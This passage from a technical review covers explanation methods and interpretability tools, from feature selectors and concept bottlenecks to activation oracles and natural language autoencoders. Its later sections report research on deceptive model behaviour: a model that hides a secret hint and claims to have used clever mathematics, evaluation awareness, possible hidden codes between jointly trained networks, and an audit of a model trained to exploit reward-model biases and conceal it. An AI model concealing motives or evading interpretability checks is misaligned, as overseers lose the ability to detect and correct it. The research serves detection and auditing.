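Suppose one explanation covers 50 of 100 applicants, another covers 45, and a third covers the five who are self-employed. If the user wants two explanations, the pair that covers the most applicants covers 95 per cent of them but none of the self-employed. A more exact search would return the same pair, because the objective counts applicants and few of them are self-employed.

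*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that a few explanations accounted for most images in each behaviour it studied, while many others applied to only a few images each. A short list of explanations would leave out these unusual cases.

A group can also have an explanation that fits it badly. If an explanation matches the model for 98 per cent of 950 applicants and for 40 per cent of the other 50, its overall fidelity is still 95.1 per cent. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure the problem as

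worst gap = overall fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group

which here is 55 percentage points. They tested four explanation methods on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, with groups defined by sex or race. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21 per cent lower than the average.

Such errors can hide discrimination. If a model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and its explanation predicts approval rates of 60 and 50 per cent respectively, the gap appears to be 10 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the distortion equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative.

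An objective can protect small groups if it explicitly accounts for them. When Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec removed the reward for having a rule for every class from their objective, the set lost its only rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. This approach requires naming the groups in advance. Balagopalan and colleagues gave more weight to poorly served groups when fitting the explanations, which narrowed the gaps between groups on some datasets but did not eliminate them.

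## Optimising explanations jointly with a prediction task

Joint training can improve the candidate explanations, whereas selection after extraction can only choose among them. The final objective is usually a prediction made from the explanation alone, but that prediction can be right for reasons that no reader could find in the explanation.

### Selectors and predictors

LIME needs thousands of queries for each case it explains. L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) instead train a network once to pick out the important features of any case in a single pass. This network, the *selector*, receives the whole input and chooses a few features. A second network, the *predictor*, receives only those features and has to give the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective as

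score = average of [ log q(y | chosen features) − λ × number of chosen features ]

Here y is the right answer, either a label from the data or a target model's output, and q is the probability the predictor gives to y. log q is 0 when q is 1 and negative otherwise. Training adjusts both networks to raise the score. INVASE uses the penalty λ, while L2X sets a maximum number of features.

The predictor is supposed to do well only if the selector picks features that matter. But the selector receives the whole input, so it can predict the answer itself and encode it in its choice of features.

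Suppose a bank's model uses two facts about each applicant: whether their home is in London and whether their employer is. It lends if the two match and refuses if they differ. Each fact is true of half of all applicants, independently of the other. A selector could show the first fact for every "no" and the second for every "yes":

| Home in London | Employer in London | Decision | Fact shown | Predictor's answer |
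|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Refuse | Home | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Refuse | Home | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Lend | Employer | Lend |
| No | No | Lend | Employer | Lend |

The predictor is always right, without using the yes-or-no answer to either question. But the explanation is worthless, because the home address alone cannot be the reason for a refusal. Half of the applicants with a London home get a loan, and so do half of those without one.

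Training favours this code because it scores −λ, while showing both facts, which is the true explanation, scores −2λ. Showing nothing for a refusal and one fact for an approval scores higher still, at −λ/2 on average. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input fully determines the class, and there are no more classes than features, the best-scoring selector never needs more than one feature per case. When the input leaves the class uncertain, the choice of features can also encode the class probabilities.

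The objective also rewards leaving out a feature that determines which other features matter. In the bank's decision tree from an earlier section, existing customers needed a steady income and new customers needed a guarantor. A selector could show the predictor only the income for existing customers and only the guarantor for new ones. The predictor would then not need the customer type as an input, so the explanation would omit it, even though the tree checks it first.

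Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the code on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. L2X chose one pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit with 96.0 per cent accuracy. A network that received the whole image reached 97.8 per cent.

### Training the predictor on random selections

Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, the separate evaluator described earlier, to expose such codes. It learns from randomly masked inputs. Their explanation method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor only on such inputs, with each feature having a 50% chance of being kept regardless of what the input contains. The selector then learns to choose features for this predictor, which never adapts to the selector's choices.

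In the London example, a predictor trained this way has learned that a home address alone leaves the odds even, so it gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. Showing one fact now scores −0.69 − λ, showing nothing scores −0.69, and showing both still scores −2λ. The selector therefore does best by showing both facts if λ is below about 0.35. If λ is higher, it shows nothing, which is not misleading.

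The digit experiment also included BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains the selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4 per cent is close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits. Separate training seems to explain the gap between BASE-X and REAL-X, since the two otherwise use the same optimisation procedure.

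On simulated data with a known rule, REAL-X always selected the feature that determined which other features mattered. The joint methods selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On one dataset, they made up 10.7 per cent of its selections, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays, according to whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X was next with 2.29. This is good evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the radiologists did not assess whether they showed what the network had used.

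Random selections are not a complete safeguard. They show about half of an image's pixels, so the predictor almost never trains on a single pixel and must extrapolate when given only one. Hsia and colleagues' codes also defeat EVAL-X on text.

Joint training therefore improved the size of the feature selections and the accuracy of predictions made from them. In these experiments y was the label in the data, so Jethani and colleagues did not measure fidelity to a separate target model. They also did not test whether the selections helped people predict the outputs on changed inputs.

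### Feature dictionaries trained on the model's output

A sparse autoencoder normally learns to rebuild an activation as accurately as possible, but the most accurate reconstruction may not be the one that best preserves the target model's output. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and only the second number affects the output. A reconstruction of (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 but loses the number that affects the output, while (0, 1) has a squared error of 100 and leaves the output unchanged.

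Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the reconstruction back into the target model, let the model finish its computation, and trained the autoencoder on the result. The target model's weights stayed fixed. The two losses are

reconstruction loss = |a − â|² + φ × (sum of feature values)

end-to-end loss = KL(output with â, output with a) + φ × (sum of feature values)

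where a is the original activation and â the reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of next-word probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The second term of each loss keeps most features inactive. A third version adds the squared differences between the original and altered activations at all later layers to the end-to-end loss.

The table compares three autoencoders for a middle layer of GPT-2 small, chosen because they damage the model's predictions by similar amounts. The model's own prediction error is 3.139.

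| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, the end-to-end versions raised the error less than 45 per cent as much as the ordinary autoencoder did. A larger dictionary or twice the training data did not noticeably help the ordinary autoencoder. The end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to run.

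When reconstructions from the plain end-to-end version replaced the original activations, the final output stayed similar but activations at later layers were far from the originals. The model might therefore have been reaching the same answer through different computations. Training again from a different random start also produced quite different features, so many dictionaries can apparently preserve the output. The version also trained to match later-layer activations mostly avoided both problems, and its features were at least as interpretable as the ordinary ones when a language model scored explanations of them.

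Braun and colleagues discuss whether training on a measure of quality makes it useless as a measure. They argue that an explanation should account for the model's performance, so it is right to optimise performance directly. This is reasonable for fidelity, but it doesn't establish whether the features are the ones the model uses, and the language-model experiments had no known set of true features to compare with.

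### Later tests of end-to-end training

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit with much less computation in Gemma 2 2B, a larger model. Karvonen trained the autoencoder on reconstruction loss as usual and added an output loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This final stage reduced the rise in prediction error by 20 to 50 per cent. At three of the four sparsity levels, the resulting autoencoder matched or beat one trained on the combined loss throughout, and training took about half the time. Even a very small adjustment to the autoencoder's weights gave more than half of the benefit, so much of the original error was probably simple to correct.

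At similar prediction error, however, the autoencoders trained on the combined loss throughout scored notably lower on several tests in SAEBench, a collection of interpretability benchmarks. One of these tests checks whether someone can change the model's answer about a city's location without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The short final stage improved some scores and worsened others. Karvonen suggests that such benchmarks may favour neatly separated features, while a model's real features could be more tangled. Even so, the scores are a reason not to assume that lower prediction error means a better explanation.

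Replacing several layers at once revealed a clearer failure. Bushnaq and colleagues put a transcoder in place of each of the four MLP blocks in their small language model and trained the transcoders on the model's output. In one setup, every transcoder received the original model's activations, and the best version raised prediction error by 0.18. When transcoders trained this way instead received activations containing the errors of earlier replacements, prediction error rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained to work with those errors raised it by 0.32 in their own setup, but by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received the original model's activations.

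A transcoder that had learned what its MLP block computes should work in both setups. These transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors, much as L2X's predictor had adapted to its selector. Transcoders trained one layer at a time did better than the mismatched ones when all four were inserted together, with a rise of 0.56 to 0.99.

End-to-end training also made the features less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts and matched each feature with its nearest counterpart. The average similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.81 for features trained on local reconstruction and 0.44 for those trained end-to-end. The researchers doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition, so low agreement need not mean that both versions are wrong, but it does make a single version harder to trust.

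### Decomposing the weights instead

Parameter decomposition applies an output loss to pieces of the model's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes an early version that used gradients to rank the pieces for each input, then trained the top few to reproduce the model's output. The user had to guess how many pieces an input needed, and gradients are often poor estimates of importance.

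Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the ranking with random removal. A small network estimates the importance g of each piece for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

strength = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength at all. The loss penalises changes in the model's output, high values of g, and any gap between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

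Removing pieces at random makes it harder for a piece marked as unimportant to contribute to the output undetected. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so both have to count as important. As in REAL-X, the randomness prevents reliance on one particular pattern of removal. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks. This tests faithfulness directly, but only on very small models built for the purpose.

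VPD, the 2026 version with the opposing program described earlier, identified about 10,000 working pieces in the small language model. On average, 205 were active at each word position. When VPD replaced the MLP blocks, prediction error rose by 0.32 to 0.42, whether or not earlier errors carried forward. The best transcoders did better in the setup they were trained for, but none was as stable across the two setups.

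VPD has worked poorly on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) showed a language model four texts on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. VPD's pieces scored 37 per cent in GPT-2 small, but only 20 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 22 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The paper's method, which is trained to reproduce each weight matrix's immediate output, scored 68, 62 and 57 per cent. Adding this local goal to VPD raised its scores by 2 to 6 points.

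Cao and colleagues decomposed a single matrix in each model, and VPD was a competitor to their own method, so someone with more experience of VPD might have got better results. Their explanation is still plausible, because the output gives only an indirect signal about what a piece does when that piece lies many layers earlier.

### Training a model to suit its explanations

The methods so far leave the target model alone. A developer who controls the model's training can instead change the model to make it easier to explain. ExpO, from Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, adds a penalty for behaviour that a straight line cannot describe:

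1. Draw several random points near a training case.
2. Run the model on them.
3. Fit the best linear explanation to the outputs.
4. Add γ times its mean squared error to the model's ordinary loss.

Suppose a model gives outputs of 1, 0 and 1 at three evenly spaced incomes. The best straight line is flat at 2/3, with a mean squared error of 0.22, so training adds 0.22γ to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by making the model's outputs closer to linear near that case, unless doing so lowers accuracy too much. The developer sets the balance between linearity and accuracy by choosing γ.

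On regression tasks such as predicting house prices, LIME's explanations of the resulting models had at least 25 per cent less error, and often more than 50 per cent less. The improvement also held for cases outside the training data. Prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed about the same on the rest. For one house, LIME's explanation of the ordinary model gave some weight to all 11 features, while its explanation of the ExpO model gave weight to only seven. In a user study, people found it easier to use explanations to change a model's prediction with the ExpO model.

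ExpO improved the local fidelity and stability of explanations, and there was some evidence that the explanations were useful. Plumb and colleagues did not compare them with a planted rule. The method also cannot explain an existing model, because it produces a new one that may decide some cases differently.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A *concept bottleneck model* makes its prediction from concepts that people can read. To identify a bird in a photograph, it first scores concepts such as "yellow legs" and "blue wings", then names the bird using only those scores, so the explanation is part of the computation.

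*Concept frustration* (2026) notes that accuracy may fall when the outcome depends strongly on concepts missing from the concept list. Joint training can avoid this loss by encoding the missing information in the scores of other concepts, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the model gives "blue wings" a score of 0.91 for every barn swallow and 0.92 for every kingfisher. A reader sees that both birds have blue wings, but the final classifier can tell them apart by the second decimal place.

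This is the same failure as the London code. One part of the model works out the answer and passes it to another part in a form that looks like an explanation. The selector encodes the answer in its choice of feature, and the bottleneck encodes it in the exact value of a score. The final prediction can therefore be perfect even when the stated reason is false. Training the concept layer on annotated images first and then freezing it stops the two parts from developing a code together, although the final classifier can still exploit unintended information in the scores.

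MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes a 2026 method that takes its concepts from the target image model instead of from an expert's list. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the model, and a multimodal language model names each one. According to the research paper, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), the language model then labels up to 1,000 images per concept as containing it or not. These labels train a concept layer on top of the frozen image model, and a linear classifier turns the concept scores into a prediction.

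The researchers allow only five concepts per prediction, partly to limit leakage. This makes explanations shorter, but five scores to two decimal places still allow about 10 billion combinations, many more than are needed to encode a bird's name. The researchers leave a fuller solution to leakage for future work. Their method was more accurate than other concept bottlenecks on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, but the lead author, Antonio De Santis, says that uninterpretable models "still outperform ours".

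*AnyBottle* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by choosing better concepts. It starts from a pool of candidates, such as sparse autoencoder features, and trains an ordinary black-box classifier as a reference. In each round, it finds cases where the bottleneck and the reference disagree and adds the concept that best explains the bottleneck's failures. It also trains with shortened versions of the concept list, so the finished model can use a few concepts for an easy input and more for a hard one. On six image datasets and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than other methods that do not use human annotations and stayed close to the reference's accuracy. These results cover the number of concepts and accuracy but not leakage, which can also occur with a short list.

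### Predictions that are the sum of their explanations

Another recent design dispenses with named concepts. Naouar, Vogt and colleagues, in *One For All*, divide a medical image into 196 patches and train one network to give each patch a contribution to each possible diagnosis. The prediction is simply the sum of the contributions. Three losses train the network together:

- The summed contributions should give the right diagnosis.
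- They should also give the right diagnosis when part of the image is masked.
- Masking some patches should not change what the contributions predict.

To measure how the explanation losses affect accuracy, Naouar and colleagues trained the same network with only the first loss. Across nine datasets, accuracy averaged 88.6 per cent without the explanation losses and 88.5 per cent with them. The largest changes were a fall of 2.5 points on breast scans and a rise of 2.0 points on retinal images.

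Explanations were scored by masking patches in order of importance and in the reverse order. A higher score means that the patches ranked as important affected the prediction more. The jointly trained network scored higher than plain gradients and attention on every dataset. On blood cells it scored 65.4, against 36.5 for gradients, but on retinal images the gap was only 20.3 to 18.3.

Part of this advantage may come from the training, since the network was trained on masked images and the test also masked images. Gradients and attention are also weak baselines, and the comparison left out the slower post hoc methods on which the design is based. No one tested whether the maps helped a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis. The contributions add up exactly, but the network processes the whole image before scoring any patch, so one patch's score can reflect evidence found in another. The third loss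 discourages this but does not rule it out.

### Rudin's argument for built-in interpretability

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand, instead of black boxes with explanations added later. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so the original model would be unnecessary. If the explanation matches in only 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether it is right in their case.

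She then disputes the usual argument for black boxes, that they are more accurate. On data with meaningful columns, such as credit or criminal records, many different models tend to predict about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. Her best-known example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal history that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used by American courts.

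The point about mismatch applies mainly to surrogates. A reason read from a decision tree and proved correct is also post hoc, but it holds without exception. Built-in explanations can also be false. A leaking concept bottleneck makes its prediction from its concept scores, but those scores carry information that the concept names don't describe. Rudin's case is strongest for models as simple as her rule list, which have no intermediate representation that could carry undescribed information.

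The evidence on whether making models easier to explain reduces accuracy depends on the kind of data. Plumb and colleagues accept that readable models may be less accurate because they limit the developer to certain model families, but on their tabular data ExpO made a flexible model easier to explain with little or no loss of accuracy. The MIT group still reports a loss on images, which have no meaningful columns to start from. *One For All* avoided this loss, but its explanations show only where the evidence is, so a doctor still has to work out what the network found there.

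Rudin's remedy also requires being able to replace the model, which a developer can do before deployment. It does not help an auditor who must explain why an existing model refused a particular applicant a loan, because a more interpretable replacement might have approved it.

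## Training language models to describe activations

An auditor who cannot replace a model (the target) can train a second model, the verbaliser, to describe the target's activations. The verbaliser is usually a copy of the target that receives them as part of its input.

This is possible because a language model converts each word of its input into a list of numbers. Activations from the target's middle layers are lists of the same length, so a program can insert them where words would normally go. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write prompts that contain a layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add an activation v to the verbaliser's own early activation h:

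new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The bars denote the length (norm) of a vector. Rescaling gives each inserted activation the same length as the one already there, so the same verbaliser can handle activations from different layers.

Training a language model to describe activations is harder than training most models because there is no dataset of correct descriptions to learn from. The main methods differ in what they train on instead.

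| Method | What the verbaliser produces | What training checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | An answer to a question | An instruction in the target's prompt |
| Activation oracle | An answer or a stretch of text | Instructions, existing labels and the surrounding text |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | A prediction of the next words, later an answer | The words that came next, later the target's behaviour |
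| Natural language autoencoder | A description | The activation, after another model has rebuilt it from the description |

### Answers known from the context

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gets the right answers for its training examples by putting them in the target model's prompt. If the prompt tells the target to talk like a pirate, a training example can combine activations from the resulting conversation with the question "What is the assistant's tone?" and an answer about pirates. An ordinary language model writes the prompts, questions and answers, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Some examples leave out the instruction's activations and include only those from the user's message or the reply, so the verbaliser has to detect the instruction's effect on later words.

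*LatentQA* calls this data "pseudo-labeled" because each answer describes the instruction, and nobody has checked that the activations contain it. If the target model ignored the instruction, training would still reward the answer about pirates. The trained verbaliser nevertheless uncovered hidden instructions better than competing methods, and it improved with more data and larger models. The survey questions how well this skill carries over to other kinds of activations.

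Activation oracles are an attempt to broaden that skill through more varied training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about instructions, from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions based on seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive
- passages in which the oracle receives up to 20 consecutive activations and has to write the words just before or after them

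The passages need no labels, so they can come from any text. In a comparison of two training sets with 400,000 examples each, the one with passages gave better results on most tests, although it contained fewer questions. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The next test used fine-tuned models with secrets, although the oracles had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internal-access method. On a Llama model that followed encoded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. A simple query-only method, which let the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is", remained competitive. The oracles matched or beat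 the best query-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

The oracles also did better than earlier verbalisers at reporting facts about invented people, a test on which Li and colleagues had found almost no success. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' own version, which used 100 people, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for untrained open models to about 14 per cent for the oracles, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The prompt contained only a name, so the oracles must have recovered some of the knowledge stored in the target's weights, though they missed most of it.

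An activation oracle gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could change a score by about ten per cent. When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. They suspect that questions make such inventions more likely by indicating what a plausible answer would look like.

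Training may help partly by getting the model to accept an unusual kind of input. In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which multiplies each inserted vector by one number and adds a fixed list of numbers. With the adapter, the model identified a vector's topic at the first attempt 94 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent without it. The fixed list alone accounted for 85 per cent of the improvement. Because the list is the same for every input, it cannot contain information about a particular vector, so the model could apparently already interpret many of these vectors once they were in a suitable form.

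### Predicting behaviour from a list of concepts

An oracle's answer gives no indication of which part of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, add a bottleneck that a person can inspect. They train two parts together on web text:

1. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads 32 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. An *encoder* takes the activations at the last 16 of them. It compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest.
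3. A *decoder*, which is a copy of the target with a small trainable addition, receives only these concepts and predicts the next 16 tokens one at a time.

Training lowers the loss

loss = −(sum over the 16 tokens of log p(token | earlier predicted tokens' true values, concepts))

The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. A separate program names each concept based on the texts that activate it most.

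The decoder receives each concept's strength as an exact number, but not the concept's name. An encoder and decoder trained together could therefore pass information through those numbers, as a leaking concept bottleneck does, and a person reading the names would miss it.

With more training data, the decoder became steadily better at predicting text, and its answers about users matched LatentQA's accuracy once the pair had trained on 36 million tokens. The concepts also became easier to interpret, but this improvement began to level off at around 100 million tokens. Nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used in a run of 72 million tokens. Adding a loss that nudged unused concepts towards current activations kept over 90 per cent of all concepts in use.

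To find the cause of the plateau, Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the same text. Ordinary autoencoders with 50 active features overtook the concept encoder when training continued beyond 36 million tokens. Autoencoders trained to preserve the target's output levelled off as the concept encoder had. The output may be too easy to predict, leaving little for the encoder to learn from once it has captured the most useful information.

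The detection tests covered three situations:

- *Jailbreaks* are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. The researchers asked whether each method recognised the harmful request. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised it in 50 per cent of cases, and every other method scored below 30 per cent. When a confusing word game hid the request, the bottleneck seemed to do harm, because removing it more than tripled the decoder's score.
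- *Secret hints* gave the target the answer to a question about a large prime number. Asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the target usually claimed to have used clever mathematics. The decoder without its bottleneck was best at revealing the hint, followed closely by LatentQA. With the bottleneck, it had some success only after 72 million tokens of training.
- *Injected concepts* were directions, such as one for oceans, that the researchers added to the target's activations while it read the word "Hi." The decoder named the concept far more often than LatentQA or the target itself.

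The hints and harmful requests were in the prompt, so anyone who read it could have found them. For jailbreaks, the researchers also asked the target to judge a transcript as an outside observer, but a stronger model might have judged it correctly. For hints, the comparison mostly measures how readily the target discloses them. The results for injected concepts are more convincing because nothing in the text revealed those concepts.

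Training the encoder and decoder together helped the decoder, which answered questions about users poorly when a frozen sparse autoencoder replaced the encoder. But the sparse autoencoder's features described the injected concepts better than the encoder's did. Joint training had produced concepts that suited the decoder but were not the best ones for a human reader.

The list can still help someone check a surprising answer. The decoder attributed about half of the target's refusals of harmful requests to legal liability, although the target itself usually cited users' safety. A concept related to legal matters was active in 48 of the 50 cases, but its description also covers full stops and references to future events, so this is weak support for the decoder's answer. The support is stronger in a second case, where Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9 and the decoder sometimes described the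 target as considering dates. Concepts related to dates were active in over 90 per cent of these cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons that respond to dates.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or known answers, because training checks each description against the activation it describes. Of the two copies of the target model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train, the *writer* (their "activation verbalizer") turns an activation h into a description, and the *rebuilder* (the "activation reconstructor") turns the description back into an activation ĥ. The rebuilder keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. The loss is

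L = average of |h − ĥ|²

where every activation is rescaled to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − mean activation|²)

If always guessing the mean activation gives an average error of 0.5, and reconstructing activations from their descriptions gives 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

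When training started from plain copies of the target, the writer produced nonsense because it had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the writer's text became garbled while the FVE rose. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at a random point and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The writer learns to produce these summaries from the target's activation at the last word, and the rebuilder learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4.

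Opus never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. The writer therefore starts out describing what a good reader would infer from the passage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

The next stage trains the writer with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its outputs, because gradients cannot pass through the writer's choice of words. For the open models in the study, the writer produces several descriptions of the same activation, and the rebuilder reconstructs the activation from each one. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, training makes the writer more likely to produce texts like the first and less likely to produce texts like the last. The rebuilder trains on the same descriptions at the same time, using ordinary gradient training. A penalty limits how far the writer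 drifts from its starting style.

The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by roughly the same amount, so further gains take increasingly more training. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Using the autoencoder is also slow, because the writer produces about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

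### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

In one example of how the parts work together, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found that, at the end of the first line, that model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme.

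The researchers took the activation at the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line. The writer's description mentioned a rabbit several times, along with carrots and the possible rhyme "habit". They then made a second version of the description with "mouse", "cheese" and "house" in place of "rabbit", "carrots" and "habit". The rebuilder turned both versions into activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction Δ, which they added to the original activation:

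new h = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

When the strength α was high enough, Opus stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The change succeeded in about half of the attempts. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

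The result is good evidence that the rebuilder can turn words into changes that affect the target. It is weaker evidence that the writer's description is accurate, because adding a "mouse" direction could make "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned.

Another experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus usually gave an even one. They then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and Opus gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no particular number to promote. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

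### Tests for hidden codes

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable. The writer and rebuilder train together, so they could develop a private code like those in the previous section, for example by using word order to store numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell.

| Change to the description | Effect on FVE |
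|---|---|
| Shuffling the points, paraphrasing, or translating into French | Small fall, which did not grow during training |
| Removing contradictions, or shortening to two or three sentences | Large fall, which may have grown late in training |

The first group of changes would have destroyed a code that relied on exact wording or order. The second group also removes ordinary information, so the larger fall is not clear evidence of a code. But a code based on the choice of subjects could survive translation. If the writer mentioned a jacket whenever an activation had some unrelated property, a French version would still mention the jacket. The researchers found little sign of hidden codes, but expect enough training would eventually produce them.

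The writer model could also copy the target model's input text instead of describing its activations. It does quote some sentences, but it can't copy the whole input because the training passages are longer than the descriptions.

### A strange habit traced to its training data

Descriptions can be useful when researchers do not yet know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In the earlier example of a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", the first obvious clue in the message. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

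They examined five such conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the right language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The model seemed to be treating the user as a foreign speaker writing in English. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found some in the training data.

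Finding the data is much stronger confirmation than another description would have been. CHIVE later found that other models could often guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone, so the autoencoder may not have been necessary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to estimate how often Opus recognised that it was being tested. They sampled 50 positions in each reply and counted the conversation as recognition if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports that this happened on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate was the same or lower when the researchers made test prompts more realistic.

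Steering the target makes it less likely that the writer simply recognised the benchmark's format for itself. Pushing Opus's activations towards representing a test raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it. But the measure is not a reliable count. In a test involving blackmail, it detected awareness less often than Opus openly expressed it, probably because it sampled only 50 positions from a very long reply.

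### An audit of a model with a planted motive

The most demanding test of the autoencoder used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a language model's replies during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

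An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, so finding the chocolate habit was not enough. Depending on the condition, the agent could talk to the model, search its training data, and use a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. The researchers trained both autoencoders only on general text that did not mention the invented study.

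| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3 per cent to 12–15 per cent | No reliable gain |
| Documents from the first stage only | No gain, because searching already worked well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

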